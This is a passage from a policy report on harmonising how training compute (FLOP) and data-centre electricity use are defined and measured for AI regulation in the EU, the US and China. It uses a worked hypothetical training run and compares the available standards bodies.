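Casper and colleagues' principles are narrower than the Commission's annex when a company downloads a free open model and trains it further. They would count only the further training, while the annex also includes the compute used to create the original model. The rules also differ on combined models. If a developer combines ten models that took 10^25 FLOP each, the Commission would count 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model, or 10^25 FLOP, arguing that combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

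Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the rules do not discourage it. Erben and colleagues oppose safety exemptions because safety training can also make a model more capable, and the two effects are hard to separate. The exempted compute would usually be tiny. For one open model with 405 billion parameters, a common method of training on human preferences took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, against 4 × 10^25 for the model as a whole. An exemption would therefore change the total too little to justify the disputes it would cause.

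Drafters don't need to settle all of these disputes. Casper and colleagues want developers to file itemized accounts that justify each estimate and exemption. If the invented developer reported its six items separately, an EU official could add up three of them and an American official all six, and each would get the figure their own rule requires. The common definition would then only have to specify what belongs in each item.

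### Counting from the model's design

One way to estimate pre-training compute uses only the model's size and the amount of training data:

C = 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. The factor of six is the rule of thumb for training mentioned earlier, and it counts the operations for each parameter and token. Two produce the output by multiplying an incoming value by the parameter and adding the result to a running sum. Two more pass the model's error back, and the last two calculate the adjustment to the parameter. Processing D tokens with P parameters therefore takes 6PD operations.

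The formula gives everyone the same answer only if they agree on what P and D mean. D is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model is trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, so D is about 10 trillion. P includes only active parameters, which matters for mixture-of-experts models because they use only some of their parameters for each token. If the invented model used 100 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its pre-training would take 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the original figure.

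A drafter also has to say what counts as one operation. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in a single step. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, counts that step as two FLOP, as chipmakers usually do. A developer that counted it as one would report 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the invented run.

The formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues checked how much this matters for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. Erben and colleagues warn that training mainly on texts of over 100,000 tokens would need a more detailed formula.

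### Counting from the chips

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute is N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in operations per second and U the utilization. A chip running at its peak for the whole period would perform L × H operations. Multiplying by N gives the figure for the whole cluster, and multiplying by U corrects for the time chips spend waiting. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

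In the invented run, the developer uses 50,000 H100s at 40% utilization. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s at FP16, so the cluster performs about 1.98 × 10^19 useful operations per second and completes the run's 7.2 × 10^25 operations in 3.6 million seconds, or about 42 days.

The number of chips, the time and the peak speed are easy to establish, so most of the uncertainty comes from utilization. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large training runs at 30% to 50%, and Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60%. A company that didn't know its utilization could calculate anything from 3.6 × 10^25 to 1.08 × 10^26 for the invented run, and the top of that range is over the 10^26 threshold.

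The Commission's annex does not define utilization, and monitoring software often reports the share of time that a chip is busy, which can be much higher than the share of peak speed it achieves. If the developer used a busy-time figure of 90%, the invented run would appear to have taken 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If it instead measured every operation the chips performed during pre-training, including recomputation, it would find a utilization of 48% and a total of 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A common definition should therefore specify that utilization includes only the operations that count toward the total.

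### What error to allow

The Commission's guidelines let developers use any method, as long as they judge the estimate accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers often have to estimate compute before training is complete. For the invented run, a reported 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP could mean a true total anywhere from 6.6 to 12.2 × 10^25. A developer could also honestly report 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25, for a model that used just over 10^25.

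The choice of method can determine whether a run crosses a threshold. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. If the chip method gave 1.4 times as much for the invented run, the developer would have estimates of 7.2 × 10^25 and 10.1 × 10^25 for pre-training alone, and could choose the one under a 10^26 threshold.

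To prevent this, Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and use their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here is 8.5 × 10^25. An annex to the study instead recommends the harmonic mean, which gives 8.4 × 10^25. The difference is small, but anyone drafting a definition from the study would have to choose between the two methods.

The two estimates are also not fully independent. Developers often calculate utilization by multiplying the measured number of tokens the cluster processes per second by the operations per token, which come from the design formula. The two methods then agree automatically, so asking for both adds very little.

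Other proposed tolerances are tighter, but they cover different things. The Frontier Model Forum's 5% allowance covers approximations such as ignoring minor calculations inside the model. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks. The invented developer could then leave out its reinforcement learning, which is 12% of their 8.2 × 10^25 total but probably has a disproportionate effect on the model's abilities.

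The design formula probably gives the best headline figure for pre-training under a common rule. Two people who use it with the same P and D will always get the same answer, whereas the chip method depends on a utilization figure that is easy to adjust. Erben and colleagues prefer the chip method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about the model. The form could also include the number of chips and the hours, which an outsider can check more easily than the size of the model or the data. With the method fixed, a margin of about 10% should be realistic for a finished run, and the Commission's 30% could remain for estimates made in advance.

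Outsiders cannot get close to this accuracy. Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if it expects to be right within a factor of three, so even its best estimates could not show whether the hypothetical run is above or below the 10^26 threshold.

### Precision, and China's capacity figures

The Commission, the Forum, and Erben and colleagues count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Casper and colleagues have no rule on precision. Equal counting makes sense because a model's abilities depend mainly on the number of operations. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained at FP32 performs only marginally better than one trained with the same FLOP at FP16.

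Precision still matters for the chip method, because the peak speed must match the number format the developer used. With the same chips, days and utilization, the invented developer's pre-training total would double to 1.44 × 10^26 if it entered the H100's FP8 speed by mistake. If it entered the FP32 speed, the total would fall to 4.9 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold. If a cluster runs several formats at once and the developer can't separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the smallest one, which may overstate the total.

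Equal counting is harder to justify when training uses only one or two bits per number. For BitNet, which is designed this way, Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of six in the design formula could fall to 0.16. They derive this from energy savings rather than a count of operations, which conflicts with their own principle. For a run the size of the invented one, equal counting would give 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while their adjusted factor would give 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

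China's official figures show how confusing a compute total can be when its numerical precision is not stated. According to China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025), the industry ministry, MIIT, gave the same figure for intelligent capacity at the end of 2024 as the National Data Administration, 90 EFLOPS out of a total of 280. A few months later, the People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025) reported the ministry's figure for intelligent capacity in the first quarter of 2025 as 748 EFLOPS.

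The first-quarter figure of 748 EFLOPS was reported as 35% of the national total. That would make the total about 2,100 EFLOPS, compared with 280 at the end of 2024, and capacity cannot have grown eightfold in three months. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) gave the ministry's figure for the end of June as 788 EFLOPS, only 5% higher than in the first quarter. The 35% looks like a leftover from the older scale, since a government plan translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, set that share as a target within a total of over 300 EFLOPS by 2025.

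The ministry must have changed how it counts. Its new figure is close to the 725 EFLOPS that the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had given for China's intelligent computing capacity in 2024, as Gu reported that February.

A switch from FP32 to FP16 could account for a gap of this size. The switch doubles a chip's rated speed under the usual rule that halving the number of bits doubles the speed, but on an H100 it raises the rated speed about fifteenfold. A mixture of chips could therefore produce the factor of eight. There is reasonable evidence that the newer figures use FP16. *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, a short news item, gives the official total for July 2026 as 2,450 EFLOPS and labels it FP16. That total is consistent with the 1,882 EFLOPS that Xinhua Daily Telegraph reported for March being on the same scale.

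The evidence that the older figures used FP32 is weaker. *The computing power industry is thriving*, an online article, labels a worldwide total of 910 EFLOPS for the end of 2023 as FP32, but that total is not the ministry's figure for China.

What is counted could also explain a lot of the gap. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025), from a Chinese government research institute, put China's computing capacity for 2023 at 230 EFLOPS when counting data center infrastructure and 435 EFLOPS when counting the computing equipment shipped over six years. About two-thirds of the larger figure, or 290 EFLOPS, was intelligent computing, more than three times the 90 EFLOPS that the ministry reported for a year later. So precision probably explains part of the jump and could explain all of it, but the published figures don't establish how much.

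The same thing could happen again. *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had adopted an FP8 format designed for upcoming Chinese chips. If the ministry also measured computing power in FP8, its total could roughly double without any new chips. Governments could avoid this by exchanging counts of each type of chip.

### Whether training compute still tracks capability

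Even a perfect definition of training compute would be of limited use if the total was no longer a good guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI, writing in 2025 with authors from Google DeepMind's AI policy newsletter, argued that this was already happening. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training took up 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced better models. Developers have since found ways to get larger gains from less compute.

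Epoch AI's main example compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high. OpenAI gave o1-high extra reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. On a set of difficult science questions, o1-high scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 48%. On hard mathematics problems, they scored 95% and 50%. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Some of the gain came from letting o1-high reason for longer when it answers, rather than from the extra training.

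DeepSeek's R1-Zero raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. In the invented run, reinforcement learning is only about 11% of the EU total, but it could account for a much larger share of the model's problem-solving skill.

Setting a separate limit is simpler than giving reinforcement learning more weight in the total, because nobody knows what the weight should be and it would change with each new training method. *How to Catch a GPU* found one treaty proposal that would ban post-training, the stage after pre-training, above 10^23 FLOP. The invented run's reinforcement learning uses a hundred times that much compute.

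The problem should also shrink as reinforcement learning uses more compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. One tenfold increase would raise the invented run's reinforcement learning from 1.0 × 10^25 to 10 × 10^25 FLOP and its EU total from 9.4 × 10^25 to 18.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That pace cannot last once reasoning training takes up most of the budget, but by then a simple total would include reasoning training.

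Distillation and synthetic data are harder to account for. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the original training compute. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, which Epoch AI describes as an extreme case. These examples are a good reason to list the compute for teachers and synthetic data separately, even where the legal total leaves it out.

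Inference poses a different problem because it mostly happens after the developer has declared its total. Ansari finds that the existing thresholds attach no obligations to inference, and concludes that they still help identify models to examine but cannot govern what happens after training. Erben and colleagues reply that thresholds for developers should not cover what users later do with a model, and that the Commission can designate smaller models, though the criteria for this are on the Commission's low-priority list.

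Like Heim and Koessler, and for much the same reasons, Epoch AI does not recommend abandoning compute thresholds. It expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most, so total training compute can still serve as a first filter. Developers should report inference compute on a separate form, because it grows for as long as people use the model and so never reaches a final figure.

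## Defining energy use so that everyone gets the same number

Electricity should be easier to count than FLOP because a meter can measure it directly. But a meter records only the electricity that passes through it, so drafters have to decide where to place the meter, whose machines it covers, and what a company without one should do.

### The measurement boundary

The invented developer trains its model on 50,000 H100 chips for 42 days. Data centers commonly install H100s in servers of eight, and the manufacturer rates each server at 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip. The rating includes the server's ordinary processors, memory and fans. At that rating, the developer's servers draw about 64 MW.

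A meter for the whole site also records power losses and the energy used for cooling. With a PUE of 1.2 the site draws about 77 MW, and with a PUE of 1.42 it draws about 91 MW. The average PUE of Chinese data centers in 2023 was about 1.4 according to SESEC and 1.48 according to *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025).

| Measured at | Power at full rating | Energy over 42 days | Energy if average draw is 80% of rating |
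|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 64 MW | 64 GWh | 51 GWh |
| Whole site, PUE 1.2 | 77 MW | 77 GWh | 62 GWh |
| Whole site, PUE 1.42 | 91 MW | 91 GWh | 73 GWh |

(The megawatts and gigawatt-hours match because 42 days is almost exactly 1,000 hours.)

A grid planner needs the figure for the whole site. The server figure is better for comparing two countries' AI programs, because cooling and losses add 13 GWh at one site and 27 GWh at the other without any extra computing.

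*AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024) compares measuring energy use at the site, the servers and the chips, and recommends the servers, where the result depends on the model and its training data, not on the building. The EU's data center rules set the measurement point slightly further upstream, at the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the battery system that keeps servers running through a power cut. A site without a UPS can measure at the power distribution unit, which feeds the racks, or at another point that the operator specifies. The expert study behind the rules preferred the UPS because a colocation company, which houses other firms' servers, can't access its customers' machines. Measuring at the distribution unit instead of the UPS should change the result little, since usually nothing between them uses power. The operator's own choice of point could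 be anywhere, so a common reporting form should include the meter's location.

Server fans are cooling equipment, but a server's meter includes their energy in the computing figure. Suppose the invented site, at a PUE of 1.2, switches to liquid cooling, which saves 5 GWh inside the servers and adds 2 GWh outside them. Its total falls from 77 to 74 GWh, but its PUE rises to 1.25. A regulator that looked only at PUE would penalise the site for this saving.

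Google has published the best evidence on how much the measurement boundary changes a real figure. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, used 0.10 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity by a narrow method and 0.24 Wh by a full one. The full figure consists of 0.14 Wh for the AI chips, 0.06 Wh for the ordinary processors and memory beside them, 0.02 Wh for idle machines and 0.02 Wh for cooling and other overhead.

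The boundary accounts for only part of that 2.4-fold difference. The narrow method counts only the AI chips. It also uses data from only the most efficient 10% of data centers, to mimic a laboratory test on busy chips. Across all of Google's data centers, the chips alone used 0.14 Wh. Widening the boundary therefore multiplies the figure by 1.7, and including all sites multiplies it by 1.4. A rule that fixed the boundary but let companies pick their sites, as the EIA's pilots did, would still allow that 1.4-fold difference.

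Google's full figure still excludes training, networks outside the data center and users' own devices. It is also an unusual median. Elsworth and colleagues rank Google's models by average energy per prompt, find the model that handles the middle prompt, and report that model's average. They avoid the mean because a small number of high-energy prompts distorts it. Their median is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would probably understate Google's total.

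The French developer Mistral AI drew its boundary differently. Its life-cycle study, reported in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), covers the manufacture of the hardware as well as the electricity for chips, processors and cooling. It gives 1.14 grams of CO2-equivalent for a 400-token reply, compared with Google's 0.03 grams for the median prompt.

Accounting differences, rather than electricity use, could explain most of that 38-fold gap. Mistral applies the emissions of the local grid, while Google deducts the clean power it buys. For 2024, Google reports 345 grams per kilowatt-hour by the local method and 94 after its purchases, a 3.7-fold difference. Mistral published no kilowatt-hour figure, and nobody can reliably calculate one from its emissions. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity, the reply would have used 3.3 Wh at 345 grams per kilowatt-hour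 or 12 Wh at 94. Both estimates are too high by an unknown amount, because some of the emissions came from making the hardware. A common form should ask for kilowatt-hours and list emissions separately.

### Metered and estimated energy

Estimates usually multiply the hardware's rated power by the hours it ran. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta does this for its Llama models, using only the chips' rating. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so Meta's method would give 35 GWh for the invented run, just over half of the 64 GWh that the server rating gives.

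Servers draw less power than their rating. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured the power draw of an eight-chip H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. While training a language model, the server drew a median of 7.92 kW, or 78% of its rating, even though its chips were 93% busy. It drew only 8.48 kW in a stress test designed to push every component to its limit.

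Newkirk and colleagues combined these measurements with published data from training runs on several servers and found that even heavy workloads averaged no more than 76% of rated power. Estimates based on rated power were off by 27% to 37%, while a model fitted to the measurements was off by about 11%. The table's 80% column is therefore closer to what a meter would show, though slightly high. The server rating overstates the invented run's 51 GWh of server energy by a quarter, and the chip rating understates it by almost a third.

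Averaging 80% of rated power cuts the run's energy by a fifth, but it doesn't by itself cut the peak that the grid has to supply. Only the stress test gives evidence about that peak. If all 6,250 servers drew 8.48 kW at once, the total would be 53 MW instead of 64 MW.

Power draw alone is a poor guide to energy use. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, first in batches of 512 images and then in batches of 4,096. The larger batches raised the server's median power draw from 4.68 to 6.26 kW, but the job ran five times faster and used 30 kWh instead of 123.

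Many companies will want to use the power sensors built into their chips because they cost nothing extra. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia chips and checked those in their own laboratory against an external meter. Most readings were within 5% of the true value. For a chip drawing 700 watts, that is an error of up to 35 watts, compared with the 5 watts stated in Nvidia's documentation.

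Yang and colleagues also found that on the A100, and in one of the H100's reading modes, the sensor averaged only 25 milliseconds out of every 100, leaving three-quarters of the running time unmeasured. With a test load that switched on and off, the energy readings varied by up to 30%. Inserting short delays, so that the unmeasured periods fell at different points in the work, cut the variation to under 5%.

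These problems are less serious for a 42-day run on 50,000 chips, because the gaps should mostly average out over weeks and the errors of individual chips should partly cancel, though Yang and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed. Nvidia has also added a counter that keeps a running total of energy. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) attributes this to the sampling problem. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the counter as its main measure because power readings averaged over a second miss short bursts of work. For chips that have the counter, a rule could require its readings at the start and end of a run.

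The bigger error comes from what chip sensors leave out. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, ran 50 models on a desktop workstation and compared two common estimation tools with a meter at the wall socket. The tools were wrong by up to 40%. Software that read the processors' sensors always underestimated energy use because it missed the power supply, cooling and other parts. Estimates based on a fixed power rating were too high for small models and too low for large ones. The size of the error may differ on an AI cluster, but the direction should be the same.

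Chip power readings leave out the rest of the server, but there may be an easy correction. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) compared chip readings with external server meters for two Nvidia models and found an almost perfectly linear relationship, with a constant gap for the rest of the server. As long as the load on the chips is steady, a company could add a fixed allowance per server, measured for each type of server it uses. A sensible rule would put server meters first, accept chip counters plus this allowance, allow rated power only as a last resort, and require the company to state which method it used.

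### Splitting a shared site's electricity

A developer that shares a building or server has to work out how much of the electricity it used. In *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a shared server's power reading overstated one job's energy use by a factor of about 11. Subtracting the server's idle power didn't help, because other people's jobs were running on the other chips.

A server with no other users consumed 210.9 kilojoules, while the reading from the one chip in use was 54.5 kilojoules. Seven idle chips, the ordinary processor and the fans accounted for the rest. Attributing all 210.9 kilojoules to the job seems right if the user booked the whole server, since nobody else could use the idle chips.

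Google avoids most of this by tracking which machines work on which model. For each machine and each hour, Elsworth and colleagues multiply the average power by the time allocated to the model, then multiply by the site's PUE to add a share of the cooling energy proportional to the electricity the machine used for that model.

Overhead can be shared fairly by electricity used or by space rented. Suppose the invented developer rents half of a site and its servers use 51 GWh, while the tenant in the other half uses 13 GWh. Cooling and losses take another 16 GWh. Shared by electricity used, the developer's part of this overhead is about 13 GWh, for a total of 64. Shared by space rented, it is 8 GWh, for a total of 59. Either method works if everyone uses it. But if the developer counts by space and the other tenant by electricity, together they report only about 11 of the 16 GWh, and the other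 5 GWh are missing from the national figures.

A data center's operator is best placed to divide energy use among its customers, because it has all the meters. German law already requires operators to tell customers each year how much energy is attributable to them, though Ebert and colleagues note that it sets no detailed method. A similar duty elsewhere would make it harder for companies to omit energy data on the grounds, allowed by the EU's Code of Practice, that a supplier didn't provide it. This should be practical for many sites, since 66% of data centers in a 2023 industry survey cited by Ebert and colleagues could track power at least by rack, and about a third could do so for individual servers. A draft IEEE standard also includes ways to separate AI work from ordinary computing on shared equipment, according to the G7 French Presidency's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic,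 or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026).

### Idle and spare machines

Spare machines add little to a training run's energy use. If the invented developer kept 2,500 extra chips on standby for all 42 days, and each idle server drew the 1.86 kW that Latif and colleagues measured, the spare machines would use about 0.6 GWh, or 1% of the run's total.

Idle hours matter much more for inference, because companies need enough machines for the busiest hour of the day. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI servers draw 20% of their rated power when idle and that inference servers will run at about 20% of capacity in 2030. On those assumptions, an H100 server that draws 7.92 kW when working would average 3.2 kW, half of it drawn while idle. A company that left out idle time could report half as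 much electricity as one that included it.

Google's idle share is much smaller, at 0.02 Wh out of 0.24 Wh. Google may keep its machines busier. The definition may also explain part of the difference, since Google's method counts a machine as idle only when it does nothing, not when it has a light load.

A common rule should count every machine reserved for a model, whether or not it is in use, and show idle energy on its own line. Idle power is also one of the least certain numbers in the field. Industry experts told Smith and colleagues that it could reach 50% of rated power in data centers that keep servers ready to answer quickly, while a hardware architect at a chipmaker confirmed the 20% figure.

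### Training and inference

Ebert and colleagues read Annex XI of the AI Act as covering only the energy used to develop a model, which they consider a serious gap. Smith and colleagues estimate that training took about 35% of the power that AI servers drew in 2024, and expect this share to fall to about 20% by 2030. On these estimates, a rule that covered only training would leave out most of AI's electricity use, and the share left out would grow.

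At 80% of rated power and a PUE of 1.2, the hypothetical training run used 62 GWh. If each prompt to the finished model took 0.24 Wh, Google's median, 257 billion prompts would use the same amount of energy. A service handling a billion prompts a day would reach that number in about eight and a half months.

A figure that combines training and inference can't be used to compare models on either one. Mistral gives a single figure of 20,400 tonnes of CO2-equivalent for training its Large 2 model and running it for 18 months, so a reader can't tell how much came from training and how much from use. Mistral suggests that developers could be required to publish the impact of training and the impact of each use separately. Ebert and colleagues propose that developers disclose the typical energy per use and that the companies deploying the model report how many times they ran it, perhaps monthly.

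The training energy figure also needs to cover the same activities as the compute total. The 62 GWh covers pre-training and the recomputation during it. The developer used another 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which would bring the total to about 80 GWh if each operation took as much electricity as in pre-training.

Energy estimated from a FLOP total will tend to be too low for work in which a model spends much of its time writing text. Writing text leaves chips waiting for data from memory, and a waiting chip still draws a lot of power. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* found that an A100 training on one text at a time reached 0.4% of its peak speed but drew 189 watts. With 128 texts at a time, it reached 28% and drew 307 watts. Training on one text at a time therefore used about 40 times as much energy per useful operation.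 Developers process many texts at once when they can, so the difference in practice should be far smaller.

### Electricity generated on site

Some data centers generate their own power. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites an estimate by the research firm Cleanview that a third of planned US data centers are "behind the meter", meaning that their power doesn't pass through the utility's meter. It also reports that gas is their main fuel.

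Leaving out on-site generation doesn't affect a reading at the servers, which use the same electricity whatever its source, but it can badly distort the site total, and PUE with it. Suppose the invented site uses 64 GWh in its servers and 77 GWh overall, of which its own turbines supply 30 GWh. An operator that read only the grid meter would report 47 GWh and a PUE of 0.73, which is impossible because a site can't use less than its own servers. That error is easy to spot, but if the turbines supplied only 5 GWh, the reported PUE would be about 1.1, which would suggest an excellent data center.

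Drafters should define site energy as all the electricity the site uses, from any source, with on-site generation listed separately so that national statisticians can match the rest against utility records. They should ask for electricity rather than fuel, because a gas turbine that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity would burn 193 GWh of gas to supply 77 GWh of electricity.

### Conflicting national totals

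Without common definitions, national and global totals are little more than guesses. *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* (Wang, Han and Wei, 2025) reports that estimates of the world's data center electricity use in 2020 range from 196 to 1,200 TWh. The highest estimate was almost certainly far too high, because it is about two and a half times the IEA's figure for 2025, which followed five years of rapid growth.

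Researchers make these estimates in two ways. The bottom-up method starts from the machines:

Electricity = number of servers × average power × 8,760 hours × PUE

Each input is uncertain, and the errors multiply. If the number of servers, their average power and the PUE are each 20% too high, the total is 73% too high. Wang and colleagues point out that servers run at under 10% to nearly 100% of capacity, that PUE ranges from about 1.1 to over 2.0, and that sales figures don't show which machines are idle or scrapped. Operators also supply some of the inputs and may have reasons to understate them.

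The top-down method starts from metered electricity, such as a utility's sales, and identifies the part that went to data centers. The metering is reliable, but identifying that part is hard because a server room in an office building often shares the building's meter, and official statistics often put data centers in a broad category such as telecommunications or commercial buildings.

Two companies run most of China's grid, which should help it to do this. But Wang and colleagues say that several agencies oversee data centers and often leave the grid companies out of planning until a site needs connecting. The grid companies then typically rely on the power demand that the operator declares. Wang and colleagues want each site's registration to include its equipment, its type of building and a direct link to its electricity meter.

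The published totals for China are hard to reconcile:

| Year | Estimate | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 200 TWh | China Daily report on the State Council's website, cited by Ye |
| 2022 | 77 TWh | Government figure, cited by Ye |
| 2024 | 100 TWh | IEA, cited by Ye |
| 2024 | 140 TWh | Caixin |
| 2025 | 150–200 TWh | Government figure, cited by Ye |

If these figures formed a series, China's data centers would have cut their electricity use by more than 60% in two years, during a construction boom, and then doubled it. Caixin's *AI Boom Puts Pressure on China's Power Grid* (2025) contains both 2024 values. It gives 140 TWh, then quotes a Bloomberg analyst's forecast of 400 TWh for 2035 as about four times 2024 use, which implies about 100 TWh.

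The measurement boundary alone can't explain the drop from 200 to 77. If the first figure covered whole sites and the second only computing equipment, the first would be about 1.54 times the second, in line with the average PUE in 2022. It is 2.6 times the second. The estimates must also differ in which buildings they count as data centers, or in what they assume about the machines inside. Neither figure comes with enough detail to determine which.

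### Why the Berkeley projections moved

The Lawrence Berkeley laboratory's estimates for the United States are much better documented, so readers can see what changed. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, 2025), a presentation of the laboratory's 2024 study, gave 176 TWh for 2023 and a range of 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. The update that Smith and colleagues published in June 2026 gives 192 TWh for 2024, 464 TWh for 2028 and 649 TWh (range 521 to 843) for 2030.

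Much of the apparent jump comes from comparing different years. For 2028, the new central estimate is near the middle of the old range. The new figure for 2023 is slightly lower than the old one, since growth of 14% to 192 TWh in 2024 implies about 168 TWh for 2023 instead of 176.

Several changes to the bottom-up inputs largely offset each other. Market researchers cut their figures for AI chips sold in 2023 and 2024. Smith and colleagues shortened the assumed life of an AI server from 5.7 years to 5, so the count includes fewer old machines. They also cut the utilization of inference servers from 40% to about 20% by 2030, after industry experts said the old figure was too high. For the H100 server above, that last change cuts average power from 4.4 to 3.2 kW.

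In the other direction, newer chips draw more power, and the update includes the custom AI chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design. The 2024 study left these out, although they were 27% of the AI chips shipped that year. Smith and colleagues had no data on where the custom chips went, so they assumed all of them were in the United States, while noting that Google rents out its own in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. If European statisticians also counted the chips in the Netherlands, adding the American and European totals would count them twice.

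Forecasts of the number of AI chips sold in 2030 fell by as much as half while forecasts of sales revenue rose, because the market is moving to fewer, larger chips. The forecasters now express future sales in equivalents of Nvidia's B300 chip.

The assumptions about idle machines remain the weakest part. When Smith and colleagues raised both idle power and inference utilization from 20% to 30% without changing the installed machines, the 2030 estimate rose by 133 TWh, close to Caixin's figure for all of China's data centers in 2024.

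Other forecasts for 2030 differ. The IEA's 2025 projection for the United States was about 430 TWh, a third lower. Its method is broadly similar, and Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to assumptions about chip sales. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, starts from construction projects instead of chips and expects data centers to use 9% to 17% of US electricity in 2030, compared with 9.5% to 15.3% in the Berkeley update.

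The EIA's proposed annual survey would give all of them a metered total to check against. If the totals disagreed, the survey would not show which assumption was wrong unless operators also reported how many AI servers they had and how much power those servers used on average.

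## Choosing a body to write the definitions

The United States, the EU and China would all have to accept the body that writes the definitions. The obvious candidates are standards bodies, where experts agree on technical definitions. Several already work on AI's energy use, but none has set out how to count training compute.

In *Small Yards, Big Tents* (2024), Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, explains that a standard is not binding until a government adopts it in law. Kerry adds that the World Trade Organization encourages governments to use international standards because differing national standards can act as trade barriers.

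### Who votes, and what makes a standard binding

| Body | Who votes | What approval takes | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1 | National standards bodies, one vote each | Two-thirds of participating members in favor, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | A government adopts it |
| ITU-T Study Group 5 | Governments, which draft together with member companies | No unresolved objection after a last round of comments | A government adopts it |
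| IEEE | Experts or companies that join the ballot | 75% turnout, with 75% in favor | A government adopts it |
| CEN-CENELEC | National bodies of 34 European countries | A majority weighted by country size | Members must adopt it; EU law can give it legal effect |

JTC 1 is the joint committee of ISO and IEC for information technology. Its subcommittee SC 42 handles AI, and SC 39 handles data centers. The United States votes through the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), an independent nonprofit, and China votes through a government agency. SC 39 has 25 voting members, according to its *SC 39 Business Plan 2025* (2025). The United States, China and each EU member state have one vote each, so European countries could in principle outvote the United States and China, although ANSI runs the secretariats of JTC 1 and SC 39.

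CEN and CENELEC, which write European standards together, are the only candidates in which neither the United States nor China has a vote, and the only ones whose work can take direct effect in EU law. If the Commission requests a standard and then lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume it complies with the part of the law the standard covers. ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, can also write such standards, but the Commission gave its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC.

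A listed standard could settle the argument over missing energy figures. The AI Act lets developers rely on the Code of Practice only until a listed standard covers the same duties. A standard that required every developer to estimate energy use would remove the Code's exception for data that a supplier hasn't provided.

The European route doesn't have to exclude the United States and China. Kerry points out that European bodies often adopt ISO/IEC standards, sometimes with changes. American and Chinese delegates could therefore help write a text in JTC 1 that later gains legal effect in Europe.

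### What the bodies have produced

| Document | Author | Stage | Does it cover training compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 20226 | SC 42 | Technical report, published July 2025 | No clause on counting it |
| L.1801, also ES 204 135 | ITU-T Study Group 5 with ETSI | In force at ITU since February 2026; ETSI's version went to a member vote in April | Mentioned once, without a definition |
| P7100 | IEEE | In development since June 2024 | Plans to report FLOP per job |
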